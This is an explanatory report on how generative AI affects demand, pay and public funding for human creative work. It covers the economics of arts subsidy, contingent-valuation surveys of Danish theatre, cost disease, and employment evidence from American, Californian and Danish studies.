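# Paying for Human Creative Work After Generative AI: Evidence on Demand, Pay and Funding, and the Measures Available

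## How creative work is paid for and what generative AI changed

Generative AI is software trained on large collections of existing work to produce text, images, sound or video on request. It became widely used in late 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Its output now competes with the work of professional novelists, illustrators, songwriters and filmmakers, many of whom already earned little. Governments, foundations and the societies that collect royalties for authors and musicians therefore face calls to step in with grants, charges on AI companies or labels for human-made work. Judging these proposals requires knowing how creators earn their money, because AI affects some kinds of income much sooner than others.

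### Where a creator's money comes from

Some creators sell finished works or receive royalties, which are a share of the price each time someone buys, streams or performs the work. Others work on commission, where a client orders and pays for a particular piece. Some earn a salary from an employer such as a game studio or an orchestra. Governments pay grants, and patrons (a foundation, a rich collector, a fan who sends ten euros a month) give money voluntarily, beyond the price of a finished work. Many creators also hold jobs that don't involve making art.

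That last source is common because more people want to write, paint, act and play music than there are paid jobs doing so, and the surplus keeps pay low. This imbalance, which the sociologists Petre and Ticona point out in *The Starving Artist vs. A.I*, is much older than AI.

Suppose an illustrator and an orchestral violinist each earn 30,000 a year. The figures below are imaginary, but the pattern is a plausible one.

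| Source of income | Illustrator | Violinist |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and royalties | 3,000 | 500 |
| Commissions | 18,000 | 2,500 |
| Employment as an artist | 0 | 24,000 |
| Public grants | 0 | 0 |
| Patrons | 2,000 | 0 |
| Unrelated jobs | 7,000 | 3,000 |

If clients switch to AI for a third of what they used to commission, the illustrator loses 6,000, a fifth of the year's income. The violinist, whose commissions are occasional sessions recording film music, loses about 830. A cut in public spending would affect the violinist's employer but not the illustrator. If the orchestra gets 40% of its budget from the government and the ministry withdraws a quarter of that, the orchestra loses a tenth of its budget and will probably have to consider cutting salaries.

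The violinist still reports no income from public grants because the public money comes through the salary, so a survey that asked artists only about grants would miss this dependence. Classifying work by who funds it is more useful than classifying artists' income by type. Market-funded work is paid for through sales, commissions, royalties, subscriptions or advertising. In publicly funded work, a government pays at least part of the bill through grants, public institutions, public broadcasters or tax relief. The violinist's playing is publicly funded under this definition, even though the audience also buys tickets.

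### The cost of the first copy

Most creative works cost a lot to make once and very little to copy. Say a novel takes 30,000 in the author's time and the editor's fees, and each further e-book costs 0.10 to deliver. The average cost of a copy is then the first cost divided by the number of copies, plus the copying cost:

average cost = 30,000 ÷ copies + 0.10

At 1,000 copies that comes to 30.10 each. At 100,000 copies it is 0.40.

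If anyone could copy the novel freely, rivals would sell it for little more than 0.10 and the author would never recover the 30,000. Copyright, the usual remedy, gives the author or publisher the exclusive right to copy the work, so the price can stay above the copying cost. With commissions and salaries, a client or employer covers the first cost directly, so nobody has to wait for sales. Grants and patronage can do the same for works that are hard to sell at all, such as a mural that every passer-by sees for free. Economists call such a work a public good because one person's enjoyment takes nothing from anyone else's and non-payers are hard to exclude.

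Live performance does not fit the formula well, because an orchestra pays its players again for every concert. This is one cause of what economists call cost disease, the rising relative cost of labour-intensive work.

Printing, broadcasting and the internet each lowered the cost of copying a work. Generative AI also lowers the cost of making the original. *google pairs nano banana update with video api* lists prices of $0.034 for a picture from one of Google's cheaper image models and $0.10 for a second of video. Google cut the video price by 30% with the next version, which Nangia (2026) announced in November in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*. That brought it to about $0.07 a second, or roughly a dollar for a fifteen-second clip.

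These prices exclude the time people spend writing requests, discarding bad results and repairing usable ones, so the true first cost is higher, perhaps much higher for demanding work. Even so, a buyer can generate a thousand attempts at a picture for $34, which is more attempts than any illustrator can offer.

AI also lowers the cost of making works that people still make. *AI and the creative industries* (Davies, Siddique and colleagues, 2025), a London School of Economics report funded by Netflix, describes how animators at the Japanese studio K&K Design use AI to draw the frames between key poses. This cut a week of work to a few hours. The example covers only one studio and one stage of production, so it doesn't show how much cheaper a whole series becomes.

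Part of the cost of making the first copy of a work has moved to training the model. Training is expensive, and the company that does it spreads the expense over everything the model produces. The model now has the cost structure of a novel, with a large initial outlay and a low cost for each additional copy or output.

### What the tools produce in late 2026

Length is no longer much of an obstacle to producing text with AI. Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) reports that the romance novelist Coral Hart told the Guardian about writing 370 novels with AI since 2025, under 21 pen names. That is more than sixteen novels a month, even counting from January 2025. Hart publishes for Amazon's Kindle and, according to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026), says speed pays because the algorithm favours authors who release a new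 book at least monthly.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that people made more than 3 billion pictures a week with the company's tools in September 2026, and its *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports 4 billion a week by early November. The tools work from a written description, a sketch or a reference photograph. They also keep a character or a product looking the same through successive edits. This consistency probably matters more to working illustrators than the beauty of any single picture, because a children's book needs its characters to look the same on every page.

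In music, the American company Suno sells a generator that turns a written idea, a voice memo, a picture or a video into a song. In *Introducing v6*, its chief executive, Shulman (2026), writes that users can edit a song with plain-language instructions, such as having a gospel choir sing the chorus or changing one word of the lyric, without altering the rest of the recording. A smaller version of the generator is free.

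AI video lagged behind other media but has largely caught up. Clips of 15 to 30 seconds with sound are now standard (gen-ai.news, *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026*, 2026). Google's model makes clips of up to 15 seconds with lip-synced speech and lets users edit them through conversation, and some of this is free to try (Oberoi, *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, 2026). The model from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, can generate 30 seconds in one pass, the length of a television commercial, and users can extend a clip to several minutes with the same characters and setting (ByteDance Seed, *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing*, 2026). ByteDance concedes that its model still needs to improve on complex motion and interactions between several subjects (王, *字节跳动发布Seedance 2.5，单次视频生成时长升至30秒*), so a crowded fight scene is still difficult to generate.

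### Displacement, dilution, complementarity and exposure

Cheap first copies can hurt human creators in two ways, and can also help them.

Displacement is a loss of paid work or sales because buyers use AI output instead. Early on, the illustrator Karla Ortiz made a living colouring comics and making art for video game companies. Ortiz told Petre and Ticona that many people cannot find such jobs today because the companies that would have hired them use AI. One artist's account cannot show how common this is, but it does show how a client can use AI for a task that it would once have paid a person to do.

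Dilution is a fall in the income or attention each work receives because far more works compete for a total that grows more slowly. Suppose a subscription service shares 1,000,000 a year among 100,000 books, or 10 per book on average. If AI doubles the number of books while subscriptions grow by a tenth, the average falls to 5.50. This happens without any reader setting out to replace a human author, and many of the new books may have human authors who used AI. Output like Hart's each month produces dilution if people read the books. In a service that pays by pages read, unopened books earn nothing from the pool.

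AI can complement human work, making it more valuable. Suppose an animated episode takes 100 hours of human labour, 60 of them on in-between frames, and AI cuts those 60 to 5. The episode now takes 45 hours. Each hour of a skilled animator's work yields more than twice as much finished film, so a studio may be willing to pay more for it. But the studio may not hire as many people. It would have to make about 2.2 times as many episodes to need the same total hours, and there would have to be enough demand for them. Davies and colleagues are somewhat optimistic, citing visual effects, where wages and employment rose as the technology improved. However, most of that history predates generative AI, and experience with tools that speed up an artist's work may not be a good guide to the effects of tools that can produce the shot themselves.

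The same purchase can complement one person's work and displace another person. In the animation studio, the artist who draws key poses gains, while the junior who drew the frames between them may lose their job.

Exposure, a cruder measure that people often mistake for a forecast, estimates how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or assist. *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, by Makridis, uses a 2024 index that gives music directors and composers a score of about 0.70, special effects artists and animators 0.54, actors 0.18 and dancers 0.04. The index combines displacement and complementarity in one number, so people in an occupation with a high score could lose work or earn more. A score of 0.70 therefore does not mean that 70% of composers will lose their work. The index does not measure dilution. It also concerns large language models, the text systems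 behind chatbots, so the score for actors may understate their exposure now that video models can generate speaking figures.

### Separating AI's effect from other causes

Exposure scores are useful mainly for sorting occupations into groups that researchers can compare. The standard method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change over the same period in a similar but less affected group. The second change serves as an estimate of what would have happened to the first group without the event.

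It takes four numbers. Here are imaginary average earnings for animators, whose exposure is fairly high, and dancers, whose exposure is close to nil:

| | Before the AI tools | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animators | 40,000 | 39,000 | −1,000 |
| Dancers | 20,000 | 21,000 | +1,000 |

Animators' pay fell by 1,000 while dancers' pay rose by 1,000 over the same years. If animators' pay would have risen as much as dancers' without AI, animators are 2,000 worse off than they would have been. The estimate is (−1,000) − (+1,000) = −2,000. Looking at animators alone would put the loss at 1,000.

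The estimate depends on that "if", which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Researchers cannot observe the world without AI, so they check whether the two groups' pay moved together in the years before the tools arrived. Similar earlier trends support the assumption but cannot rule out a later shock that hit only one group. Dancers are a risky comparison because theatres closed in the pandemic and then reopened, and a rebound in dancers' pay would make AI look more harmful to animators than it was. The estimate also depends on whether researchers expect pay in the two groups to grow by the same amount or the same percentage. Dancers' pay rose by 5%, and 5% of an animator's 40,000 is 2,000, so assuming equal percentage growth would put the loss at 3,000 instead of 2,000.

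Two further problems can hide a real loss. If AI also harms the comparison group, subtracting that group's change makes the estimated loss too small. And if the worst-paid animators leave the field, average pay rises even if no one who remains earns more.

Makridis studied American artistic occupations between 2017 and 2024 and estimated an effect of generative AI on pay that was not distinguishable from zero. The data cover the first years of ChatGPT but stop before the image, music and video models of 2026 came out.

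### Four questions, in order

Someone deciding whether to support human creative work has to answer four questions, and it saves a lot of confusion to keep them apart.

1. Has demand for human creative work fallen, in jobs, commissions, sales or public funding?
2. Has the amount or variety of work that people make fallen as well?
3. If so, does that matter, and to whom?
4. Which measure would help, at what cost?

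A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. Demand may fall while output holds up, because people who love the work keep doing it for less money or none. Output may fall in a field where few people would miss it. Fewer stock photographs of people shaking hands, for example, is a loss to the photographers but to hardly anyone else. The photographers may still deserve help, but helping people who have lost income is a different policy from one meant to increase the amount of art produced. The choice of measure also depends on which of the mechanisms is at work, since a label that tells buyers a person made the picture can only help where buyers care about that.

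## Deciding what deserves support and why

A fall in the amount of creative work matters to the people who buy or make it. Many taxpayers do neither, so spending taxes on creative work needs a further reason. Economists usually look for that reason in the work's benefits to people who haven't paid for it.

Suppose a play costs 35,000 to stage and 1,000 people would each pay up to 30 to see it. The theatre can collect at most 30,000, so it cancels. If nobody else cares about the play, cancelling is sensible, because the play would cost more than it is worth. But suppose 10,000 other townspeople would each give 1 to live in a town that puts on such plays. The play is then worth 40,000, but the theatre still cancels because it has no way to charge those people. A grant of 5,000 would close the gap. Much of the dispute over arts subsidy is about how many such people there are and how much they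 care.

### Benefits to people who don't buy

Frey's *Public support*, a chapter in a handbook on cultural economics, gives the standard list of such benefits. Some people who rarely go to the opera value being able to go (option value). Others will never go but are glad the opera house exists (existence value), or want later generations to have it (bequest value). An admired company can also bring a country prestige, and experimental art may encourage people in other fields to take risks.

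Unlike a street mural, an opera is not a public good in the full sense, because ushers can turn away people without tickets and each seat holds one person. The case for subsidising opera therefore depends heavily on benefits to people who don't attend.

Frey rejects the argument, often made to officials, that a festival deserves money because it fills hotels and restaurants. Visitors pay for their rooms and meals, so this trade involves no unpaid benefit that would justify support, and a sports event might have filled as many rooms.

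Two other arguments don't depend on unpaid benefits. The first is that art is a merit good, something people ought to have more of than they would choose to buy. This conflicts with the usual assumption in economics that people know what suits them, and it requires someone to decide which art is good enough. The second, that people on low incomes should have equal access to art, is easier to accept. *Culture as Foundational*, a working paper summarised by Thomson (2026) in *Research spotlight February 2026*, makes a current version of the case by treating culture as essential infrastructure, like water or healthcare.

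Frey also lists artists' low incomes as a possible reason for support, but that is an argument about poverty and applies equally to poor cleaners. Someone who wants to help artists in particular needs to say what the public gets from their work.

### Asking people what they would pay

Existence value has no market price, so researchers estimate it by asking people what they would pay, a method called contingent valuation. Bille Hansen (1997), in *The Willingness-to-Pay for the Royal Theatre in Copenhagen as a Public Good*, applied it to the Danish national theatre, which puts on opera, ballet and plays. The state gave the theatre about 266 million kroner a year, more than 80% of its budget, although 68% of Danes never went there. Bille Hansen estimated that visitors got about 42 million kroner of enjoyment beyond what they paid for tickets. The subsidy was worthwhile only if the theatre's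 total benefit was much larger than that.

In autumn 1993, interviewers asked 1,843 randomly chosen Danes, mostly by telephone, what was the most they would pay in taxes each year to support the theatre. The interviewers first told a random half that the average adult already paid about 60 kroner, or $10.50.

| | Told about the 60 kroner | Not told | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median answer, kroner | 60 | 60 | 60 |
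| Average answer, kroner | 79 | 259 | 154 |
| Answered "don't know" | 8% | 37% | 23% |
| National total using the average, million kroner | 350 | 1,165 | 690 |

Bille Hansen then made the estimate more cautious. The highest answer, 8,000 kroner, came from someone who had never visited the theatre and believed that every Dane already paid that much, so Bille Hansen dropped it. Many respondents wanted the state to spend more on culture but not if taxes had to rise, so Bille Hansen capped their answers at 60 kroner. The average fell to 104 kroner and the national total to 467 million, still well above the subsidy. Before these adjustments, people who didn't use the theatre accounted for 82% of the total, so they do seem to have valued it.

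It is harder to say how much they would really pay. Of the people who heard about the 60 kroner, 45% answered exactly 60, so many of them may have repeated the figure instead of working out their own. Respondents also didn't have to pay the amounts they named on the telephone. When the same respondents said how often they had visited the theatre, their answers implied between 508,000 and 819,000 visits a year, compared with the 421,000 the theatre had counted.

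The average also depends heavily on a few large answers, falling from 154 to 111 kroner when the 20 answers above 1,000 kroner are removed. The median, which these answers barely affect, gives a national total of about 270 million, only just enough to cover the subsidy. The median is the better guide to what a majority would approve in a referendum, but the average is better for judging whether total benefits exceed total costs, even though some people lose.

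The 18% who answered zero might place no value on the theatre, or they might have been objecting to the question. Bille Hansen accepted most of the zeros as real valuations because nearly all of these respondents were non-visitors, and they tended to have lower incomes and live further from Copenhagen. But the interviewers didn't ask them why they answered zero.

Newer surveys raise the more basic problem that people's answers may not reflect how much they would lose. In *Can International Benefit Transfer in Cultural Economics Produce Reliable Estimates?*, Wiśniewska, Bille and colleagues (2026) compare two surveys. In the first, from 2020, Danes said they would pay an average of 218 kroner a year for the country's other publicly supported theatres. The second, from 2018, offered 2,863 Poles lower taxes in exchange for fewer performances. The Poles wanted about as much compensation for a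 50% cut in performances as for a 25% cut, even though they would lose twice as many.

The form of the question also affects the estimate. Based on the Polish answers, keeping current services was worth about 155 zloty a year per person. People generally demand more to give something up than they would pay to keep it, so the researchers divided that figure by 3.28, a ratio from earlier studies, and got 47 zloty.

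Bille, who published the 1997 study as Bille Hansen, reports that focus group members for the 2020 survey were willing to contribute to theatres and museums but couldn't link an amount to any particular change in what these offered. Bille and Storm (2024), in *The Benefits and Attractiveness of Local Theatres*, found that the type of local theatre mattered only to people who went. The answers of people who didn't go may express general goodwill towards having a theatre in town rather than a calculation of personal benefit.

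*Cultural value as meaning making* argues that cultural value can't be measured in economic terms at all. That may be true, but a government still has to divide its money between theatres and hospitals. Surveys can show whether people who don't go to the theatre accept paying something towards it, but they are poor evidence of the exact amount and even worse evidence of which plays to fund.

### Why live performance keeps getting dearer

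A theatre can need more money every year without wasting any because of cost disease, which the American economists Baumol and Bowen described in *Performing Arts* (1966). Baumol later illustrated it, in the Symphony Orchestra Institute's *Symphony Orchestra Economics*, with a half-hour Haydn symphony for 30 players. Performing it takes 15 hours of labour, as it did in the 18th century, while the labour needed to make a car was falling by more than 3% a year.

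Orchestras have to raise pay roughly in line with other employers or they will eventually run out of good players. A car maker can offset higher wages by using fewer hours per car, and an orchestra can't do the same with Haydn. Suppose wages rise by 2% a year after inflation, productivity elsewhere rises just as fast, and the orchestra's productivity doesn't change. The cost of a concert relative to other goods after *t* years is then

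relative cost = 1.02^*t*

which reaches 2 after about 35 years.

AI can interrupt this rise. Suppose a theatre has a budget of 100 and spends 40 of it on tasks such as writing grant applications, marketing and designing posters. If AI cuts the cost of those tasks by 90%, they cost 4 and the whole budget drops to 64. The other 60 still pays for people and keeps rising by 2% a year.

| | Before AI | Just after AI | About 24 years later |
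|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can do | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Tasks people still do | 60 | 60 | 96 |
| Total | 100 | 64 | 100 |

The theatre is still better off with AI, because its costs would otherwise have reached 160 by then. But the saving happened only once, and wages keep rising.

A 90% saving on administration is plausible. *AI Protected Creative Practice* reports that BRiGHTBLACK, a small British arts company, spent about 64 working days in 2025 on funding applications that failed. The company then built an AI tool, and applications that had taken three days to a week took three to five hours, a saving of very roughly 80 to 90%. This is the company's account of its own software, and the benefit may not last. If every applicant can write a polished bid in an afternoon, funders will receive more bids but have no more money to give.

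The arithmetic looks very different for recorded work. Doyle and Baumann (2024) argued in *New Research Paper* that AI hadn't cured cost disease in the media because people still did the core creative work. That was reasonable given the tools of 2024, but current tools can make a whole song or a 30-second commercial. If AI cut the total cost of a production by 90%, and that cost then rose with wages at 2% a year, it would take about 116 years to return to its original level. Cost disease will probably become even more concentrated in live work, where audiences pay to see people perform.

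AI could also make the problem worse. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models public services in general, which use more labour than private production does, so their relative cost rises as labour becomes more expensive compared with machines. If AI made the rest of the economy so productive that wages rose by 4% a year, the theatre in the example would be back at 100 in 12 years instead of 24. If AI pushed wages down, the theatre's costs would fall, but its audience would have less money for tickets.

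Rising costs are not by themselves a reason for subsidy. Rushton points out in *B is for Baumol & Bowen* that haircuts and restaurant meals have the same problem, and people pay more for them. The wage growth that makes concerts more expensive also raises the audience's incomes. Someone who earns 25 an hour works two hours to buy a ticket for 50. If both figures double, the ticket still takes two hours' work to buy.

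Audiences may decide that live music is no longer worth it. Rushton's high school used to hire professional bands for four or five dances a year, but later replaced them with disc jockeys. Whether that change justified public funding depends on whether anyone outside the dances lost something.

If there is already a good reason for a subsidy, cost disease affects its size. A grant that covers 40% of a theatre's costs and rises only with general prices will cover 20% after 35 years, without anyone having decided to reduce the funder's share.

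### The case against subsidy

The American economist William Grampp argued in *Pricing the Priceless* (1989) that art is an economic good like others and that subsidies largely benefit the people who lobby for them. Such critics doubt that art benefits third parties more than many unsubsidised activities do, such as keeping a front garden that passers-by enjoy.

Frey replies that most cultural economists believe the arts produce larger outside benefits than other activities. A consensus among people who study the arts for a living is not very strong evidence, and the best direct test so far gives the critics some support. *Cultural Capital Externalities* (Bille and Honoré, 2025) used a national Danish ticket scheme to estimate how more theatregoing affects other people. It found benefits for people who went to the theatre and none for people who didn't. Theatregoers may just enjoy having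 more people to discuss plays with. The study had to measure benefits by what people said they would pay, so it has the same weaknesses as the surveys, but its result still counts against the claim that theatre improves life for the whole town.

Public-choice economists, who study how self-interest shapes political decisions, also object that governments may not improve matters even if the market provides too little art. Politicians want to win elections, officials can follow their own tastes, and well-organised institutions are good at lobbying. Frey accepts that money therefore tends to go to opera houses and national theatres, while experimental artists get little. This bias matters more now that AI competes with human work. Freelance illustrators' commissions are much easier to replace than an opera house's work, but illustrators usually have nobody with an opera director's access to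 ministers.

Frey answers that government failures should be compared with market failures, and that citizens have been willing to approve substantial arts funding when they could vote on it directly. Having several public funders also helps, because an artist rejected by one can try another. These are good reasons to design subsidies carefully, but voters who approve funding for an opera house in a referendum might not approve it for illustrators.

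The objection that subsidies go to the well-off is harder to answer. Baumol and Bowen collected more than 29,000 questionnaires at 153 performances and found that audiences were very well educated and comfortably off. Only about 3% of Americans attended such a performance in a year. Frey concedes most of the objection when he replies that the main beneficiaries are the upper middle class and not the very rich, who have less time for a long evening at the opera.

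A better reply is that people outside the audience also benefit, though the Danish survey only partly supports this. Non-visitors who knew the tax cost offered an average of 68 kroner, slightly more than the 60 they were paying. But the people who offered nothing had below-average incomes, and some of them were subsidising other people's visits through their taxes. The British economist Alan Peacock, who was more sympathetic to public support than Grampp, preferred to fund audiences, for instance through vouchers, rather than institutions. Vouchers can be directed to the poorest people, but they don't help those who don't want to attend.

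### Which reasons require a human maker

Economists developed these arguments when people made nearly all art, so they rarely had to say whether the public benefited from the work itself or from a person having made it. The distinction matters now that AI can produce work cheaply. If AI could supply a work that the public liked just as much as a human one, some reasons for paying a person would disappear, but others would remain.

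| Reason for support | If AI supplied an equally good work |
|---|---|
| Passers-by enjoy a mural | Satisfied |
| People on low incomes can afford art | Satisfied, often more cheaply |
| People encounter demanding work they wouldn't have bought | Mostly satisfied |
| The town has a live company that residents could visit | Not satisfied |
| A performing tradition survives | Not satisfied |
| The country is proud of its artists | Probably not satisfied |

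Cheap AI output weakens the case for publicly funding human work when AI can provide the benefit that justified the funding. No single neighbour will pay 5,000 for a mural design, so the council may have to, but a neighbour might as well pay 5 for an equally good design made by AI. A council that still wants to hire a painter then needs a reason beyond the pleasure people get from looking at the mural. AI work will often be worse than human work, and where it is, the ordinary arguments for public funding still apply to whatever the public would miss.

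Preserving a skill can be a reason to support human makers. Bille Hansen counts the survival of the Bournonville tradition, a Danish style of ballet, among the benefits of the Royal Theatre. A film can preserve one performance of a Bournonville ballet, but only trained dancers can perform it again, and the theatre can't stage these ballets with half as many dancers, so paying for the tradition means paying people to practise it. The same reasoning applies to any skill that passes from person to person, provided that someone other than its practitioners would miss it.

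Other arguments seem to require people but depend on what AI can do. Bille Hansen also lists as a benefit that actors who train at the theatre later appear in films and television, where people who never go to the theatre enjoy their work. This benefit lasts only as long as film and television companies want human actors. Bille's more recent work attributes much of theatre's value to what audiences learn from it and use in their dealings with others. A good play by an AI might have the same effect.

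Many buyers will pay more for a work because they believe a person made it. This human premium shows that human making has value, but it doesn't by itself justify a subsidy, since buyers can pay the premium themselves if they can tell which works were made by people. Public support is justified only if people who don't buy the work also care that a person made it.

Two further arguments concern makers rather than audiences. AI companies may need new human work to train future models, which would make that work useful to many people besides its buyers. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how companies train models on creators' work without paying for it, then compete with those creators. Because this complaint is about unpaid use, it is a stronger argument for charging the companies than for spending general taxes.

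The Danish and Polish surveys don't measure how much the public values human making, because they predate ChatGPT and respondents had no reason to imagine an AI alternative. A ministry could find out by using a split sample, as Bille Hansen did. Interviewers would describe the same programme of new plays to everyone, tell a random half that people wrote them and the other half that AI did, and ask both halves what they would pay in taxes. The most useful answers would come from people who never go to the theatre. If these people offered the same amount in both halves, the ministry would have evidence that they valued having the plays and didn't much mind who wrote them.

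## Measuring jobs, pay and commissions

Estimates of how much work human creators have lost to generative AI range from no measurable loss to as much as half the demand for some freelance writing and translation. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers count different things. Official statistics mostly cover jobs, data from freelance marketplaces cover the projects clients advertise, and surveys of artists record the losses that respondents notice and choose to report.

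The illustrator whose clients switched to AI for a third of their commissions lost 6,000 a year. Payroll figures don't show this loss because the illustrator has no employer. A household survey would still count the illustrator as a working artist, but with a lower income. Marketplace data would show the loss only if the clients used to advertise there, and the illustrators' association would learn of it only if the illustrator filled in its questionnaire.

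### Artists' earnings in official statistics

The estimate of a near-zero effect on American artists' pay comes from Makridis (2025), *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, which uses two official sources. The Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics collect wages and headcounts from employers, so they leave out freelancers. The American Community Survey collects data from households and includes freelancers. In both sources, Makridis compared more exposed artistic occupations with less exposed ones from 2017 to 2024. This year-by-year comparison, called an event study, shows whether a gap opened before or after ChatGPT's release.

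The expected effect on pay in each occupation depends on its score on the exposure index. If pay fell by 1% for every extra 0.1 of exposure, composers (0.70) would lose about 6.6% relative to dancers (0.04). In the employer data, the estimated effect was slightly above zero and could easily have been chance. In the household data, Makridis found that more exposed artists earned modestly more in 2023 and that this gain shrank somewhat in 2024.

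A near-zero estimate can mean either that researchers have ruled out a large effect or that the estimate is too uncertain to do so. *Post-ChatGPT* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) quotes Makridis as saying that the standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an estimate, were high. If an estimate were a gain of 1% with a standard error of 3 percentage points, the usual 95% range would run from a loss of about 5% to a gain of about 7%, so a real loss of 4% would be compatible with the data.

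Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study gives a firmer answer, though not about artists in particular. It linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in eleven exposed occupations to official employment records. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reports that the results ruled out effects larger than about 1% on earnings or hours. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, so they are about as old as Makridis's data.

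Makridis's results for employment were less stable. Only some versions of the calculation showed weaker job growth in 2023 for the more exposed artists. Employers can stop hiring long before they cut anyone's pay, so an early loss would probably appear in employment first.

Hours changed more clearly, rising from 2022 and staying higher through 2024. If an artist's annual earnings stay at 30,000 while hours rise from 1,500 to 1,575, hourly pay drops from 20 to about 19, but annual earnings data would not show the drop. Recovery from the pandemic is at least as likely as AI to explain the longer hours, because ChatGPT came out on the last day of November 2022, too late to start a rise that shows up in that year's figures. AI might still contribute, for instance if clients start to expect more drafts.

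### California's 114,000 lost jobs

California's creative industries shrank from about 848,000 jobs in late 2022 to 734,000 in 2025, a fall of about 14%. Film, television and sound lost 29.6% of their jobs, and traditional media lost 33.8%. *Creative Disruption* (2026), a report from Otis College, a Los Angeles art school, concludes that AI isn't responsible. Its job counts come from employers' unemployment insurance records.

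The report relies on shift-share analysis, which separates local changes in employment from national changes in the same industries. For example, a state with 1,000 film jobs might lose 250 of them over a period when total national employment grows by 4% and national film employment falls by 10%.

| Part of the change | Calculation | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| National: growth of the whole economy | 1,000 × 4% | +40 |
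| Industry: film compared with the whole economy | 1,000 × (−10% − 4%) | −140 |
| Regional: the state's film industry compared with the country's | 1,000 × (−25% + 10%) | −150 |
| Total | 1,000 × −25% | −250 |

If the state's film industry had lost jobs at the same rate as the country's, it would have lost 100, the sum of the first two rows. The other 150 job losses are specific to the state.

Otis College calculates that California would have lost 57,000 of the 114,000 jobs it lost if it had followed national trends. It attributes the other 57,000 losses largely to the state's high costs. Prices there are about 11% above the national average and housing costs more than 50% above, so employers tend to put lower-paid roles elsewhere.

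This arithmetic cannot show whether AI caused any of the losses. If AI had destroyed film jobs at the same rate in every state, those losses would all appear in the industry row, along with losses from any other nationwide cause. The split is also imprecise, because California employs so many of the country's film workers that its own losses pull down the national figure, making part of a purely Californian problem look like an industry trend.

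Otis College therefore ran other tests. If high costs had led Californian firms to replace workers with AI faster than firms elsewhere, the state should have fallen furthest behind the country in the sectors most exposed to AI, but it didn't. This is decent evidence about the 57,000 job losses specific to California, though not about the rest.

Another test used three exposure indices to track employment in the quarter of creative occupations most exposed to AI. It grew faster than employment in the wider economy after 2022, while the number of working actors and dancers, who have little exposure, fell. That is hard to reconcile with mass displacement of writers and artists. However, the exposed group includes software developers, whose growth could hide a loss among illustrators. The figures also come from a household survey that counts anyone who did an hour's paid work in the survey week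 as employed, so an illustrator whose commissions had halved would usually still count.

The researchers also interviewed more than 20 people working in visual effects, animation, editing and software. None said AI had replaced an entire role. But one video editor said there was no longer a budget for an assistant editor, only talk of the great tools available, which an assistant would count as a lost job. Another interviewee kept quiet about using AI for fear of seeming expendable. The researchers didn't interview people who had already left these fields, who are the most likely to have lost a job to AI.

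The tests make it unlikely that AI caused most of California's losses up to 2025, but they don't rule out that it caused some. In its recommendations, Otis College is more careful than in its headline and describes the downturn as "not primarily the result of AI".

### National losses and the end of the streaming boom

More recently, Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, counted more than 200,000 jobs lost in creative industries across the United States over the four years to September 2026, about 50,000 of them in the last year. Film and television lost more than 100,000, nearly a third of their jobs, and publishing lost more than 70,000.

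The California and national counts cover different industries, so they don't show that California accounts for over half of the national loss. Otis College's count, for example, includes fashion and architecture. A larger figure, 370,000 jobs lost since 2022, covers the entire information sector, which, as Axios explains, includes telecoms and web hosting.

Politano considers AI's share of the job losses extremely difficult to prove, but sees the clearest sign of it in the fact that every digital branch of the arts is losing jobs while in-person entertainment is growing. Wilkins (2026) reported the same count in *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*, a headline that blames AI without qualification. Politano's caution is justified because other causes would produce much the same pattern. Live venues were recovering from the pandemic just as the film industry was coming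 down from a boom.

That boom, known as Peak TV, came from streaming companies competing for subscribers. They commissioned far more programmes than subscriptions could pay for, made huge losses and then cut their production budgets. Axios adds that studios merged, production moved out of the United States and companies cut the excess staff they had hired after the pandemic. Newspapers and magazines had been losing jobs for decades. Advertisers moved their money from television and print to digital formats that need smaller productions.

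California's high costs can't fully explain the film losses, because New York has lost a quarter of its film jobs (Gioino, 2026, *Creative class guru Richard Florida confronts 189k job wipeout*). A nationwide production slump explains the losses in both states.

The best reason to doubt that AI started the slump is that film employment was already falling in 2023, when AI video was nowhere near good enough to replace a crew. Today's video tools are far better, so AI is a more plausible cause of the latest losses, which Politano describes as accelerating. Film workers could also lose jobs to AI without any studio using it, because viewers are spending less time on films and series and more on social media videos, a growing number of which are made with AI.

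Figures for individual film occupations would help separate these causes. When studios make fewer programmes, carpenters and drivers lose work along with animators. If studios were replacing people with AI, storyboard artists and junior effects staff should lose work faster than carpenters on the same productions. The fall in the number of working actors, who have low exposure scores, fits a production slump better than replacement by AI.

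*AI Skill Demand and Employment Stratification in Copyright-Intensive Information Industries* (Palmedo, Lutes and Safner, 2026) more formally compares employment in American film and sound recording, publishing, and broadcasting with employment in all other industries. Between the last quarters of 2022 and 2024, employment fell by 6.0% in the first group and rose by 3.9% in the second, a gap of 9.9 percentage points. The two groups had moved in parallel before ChatGPT, which is the standard check for difference-in-differences. But the comparison has the same difficulty, because the streaming boom ended at about the time ChatGPT arrived and only the first group includes Hollywood. Palmedo and colleagues therefore don't claim that AI caused the gap.

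They also found that where job advertisements asking for AI skills increased, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the three industries tended to fall, and that this link became stronger after 2022. Graduates tended to gain, although by less than before. In the wider American economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. In Denmark, however, a newer study by Humlum and Vestergaard, cited in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), found that AI adoption was not the main reason for the fall in early-career employment. AI may be closing off entry-level jobs in creative industries, but the evidence specific to those industries shows only a correlation.

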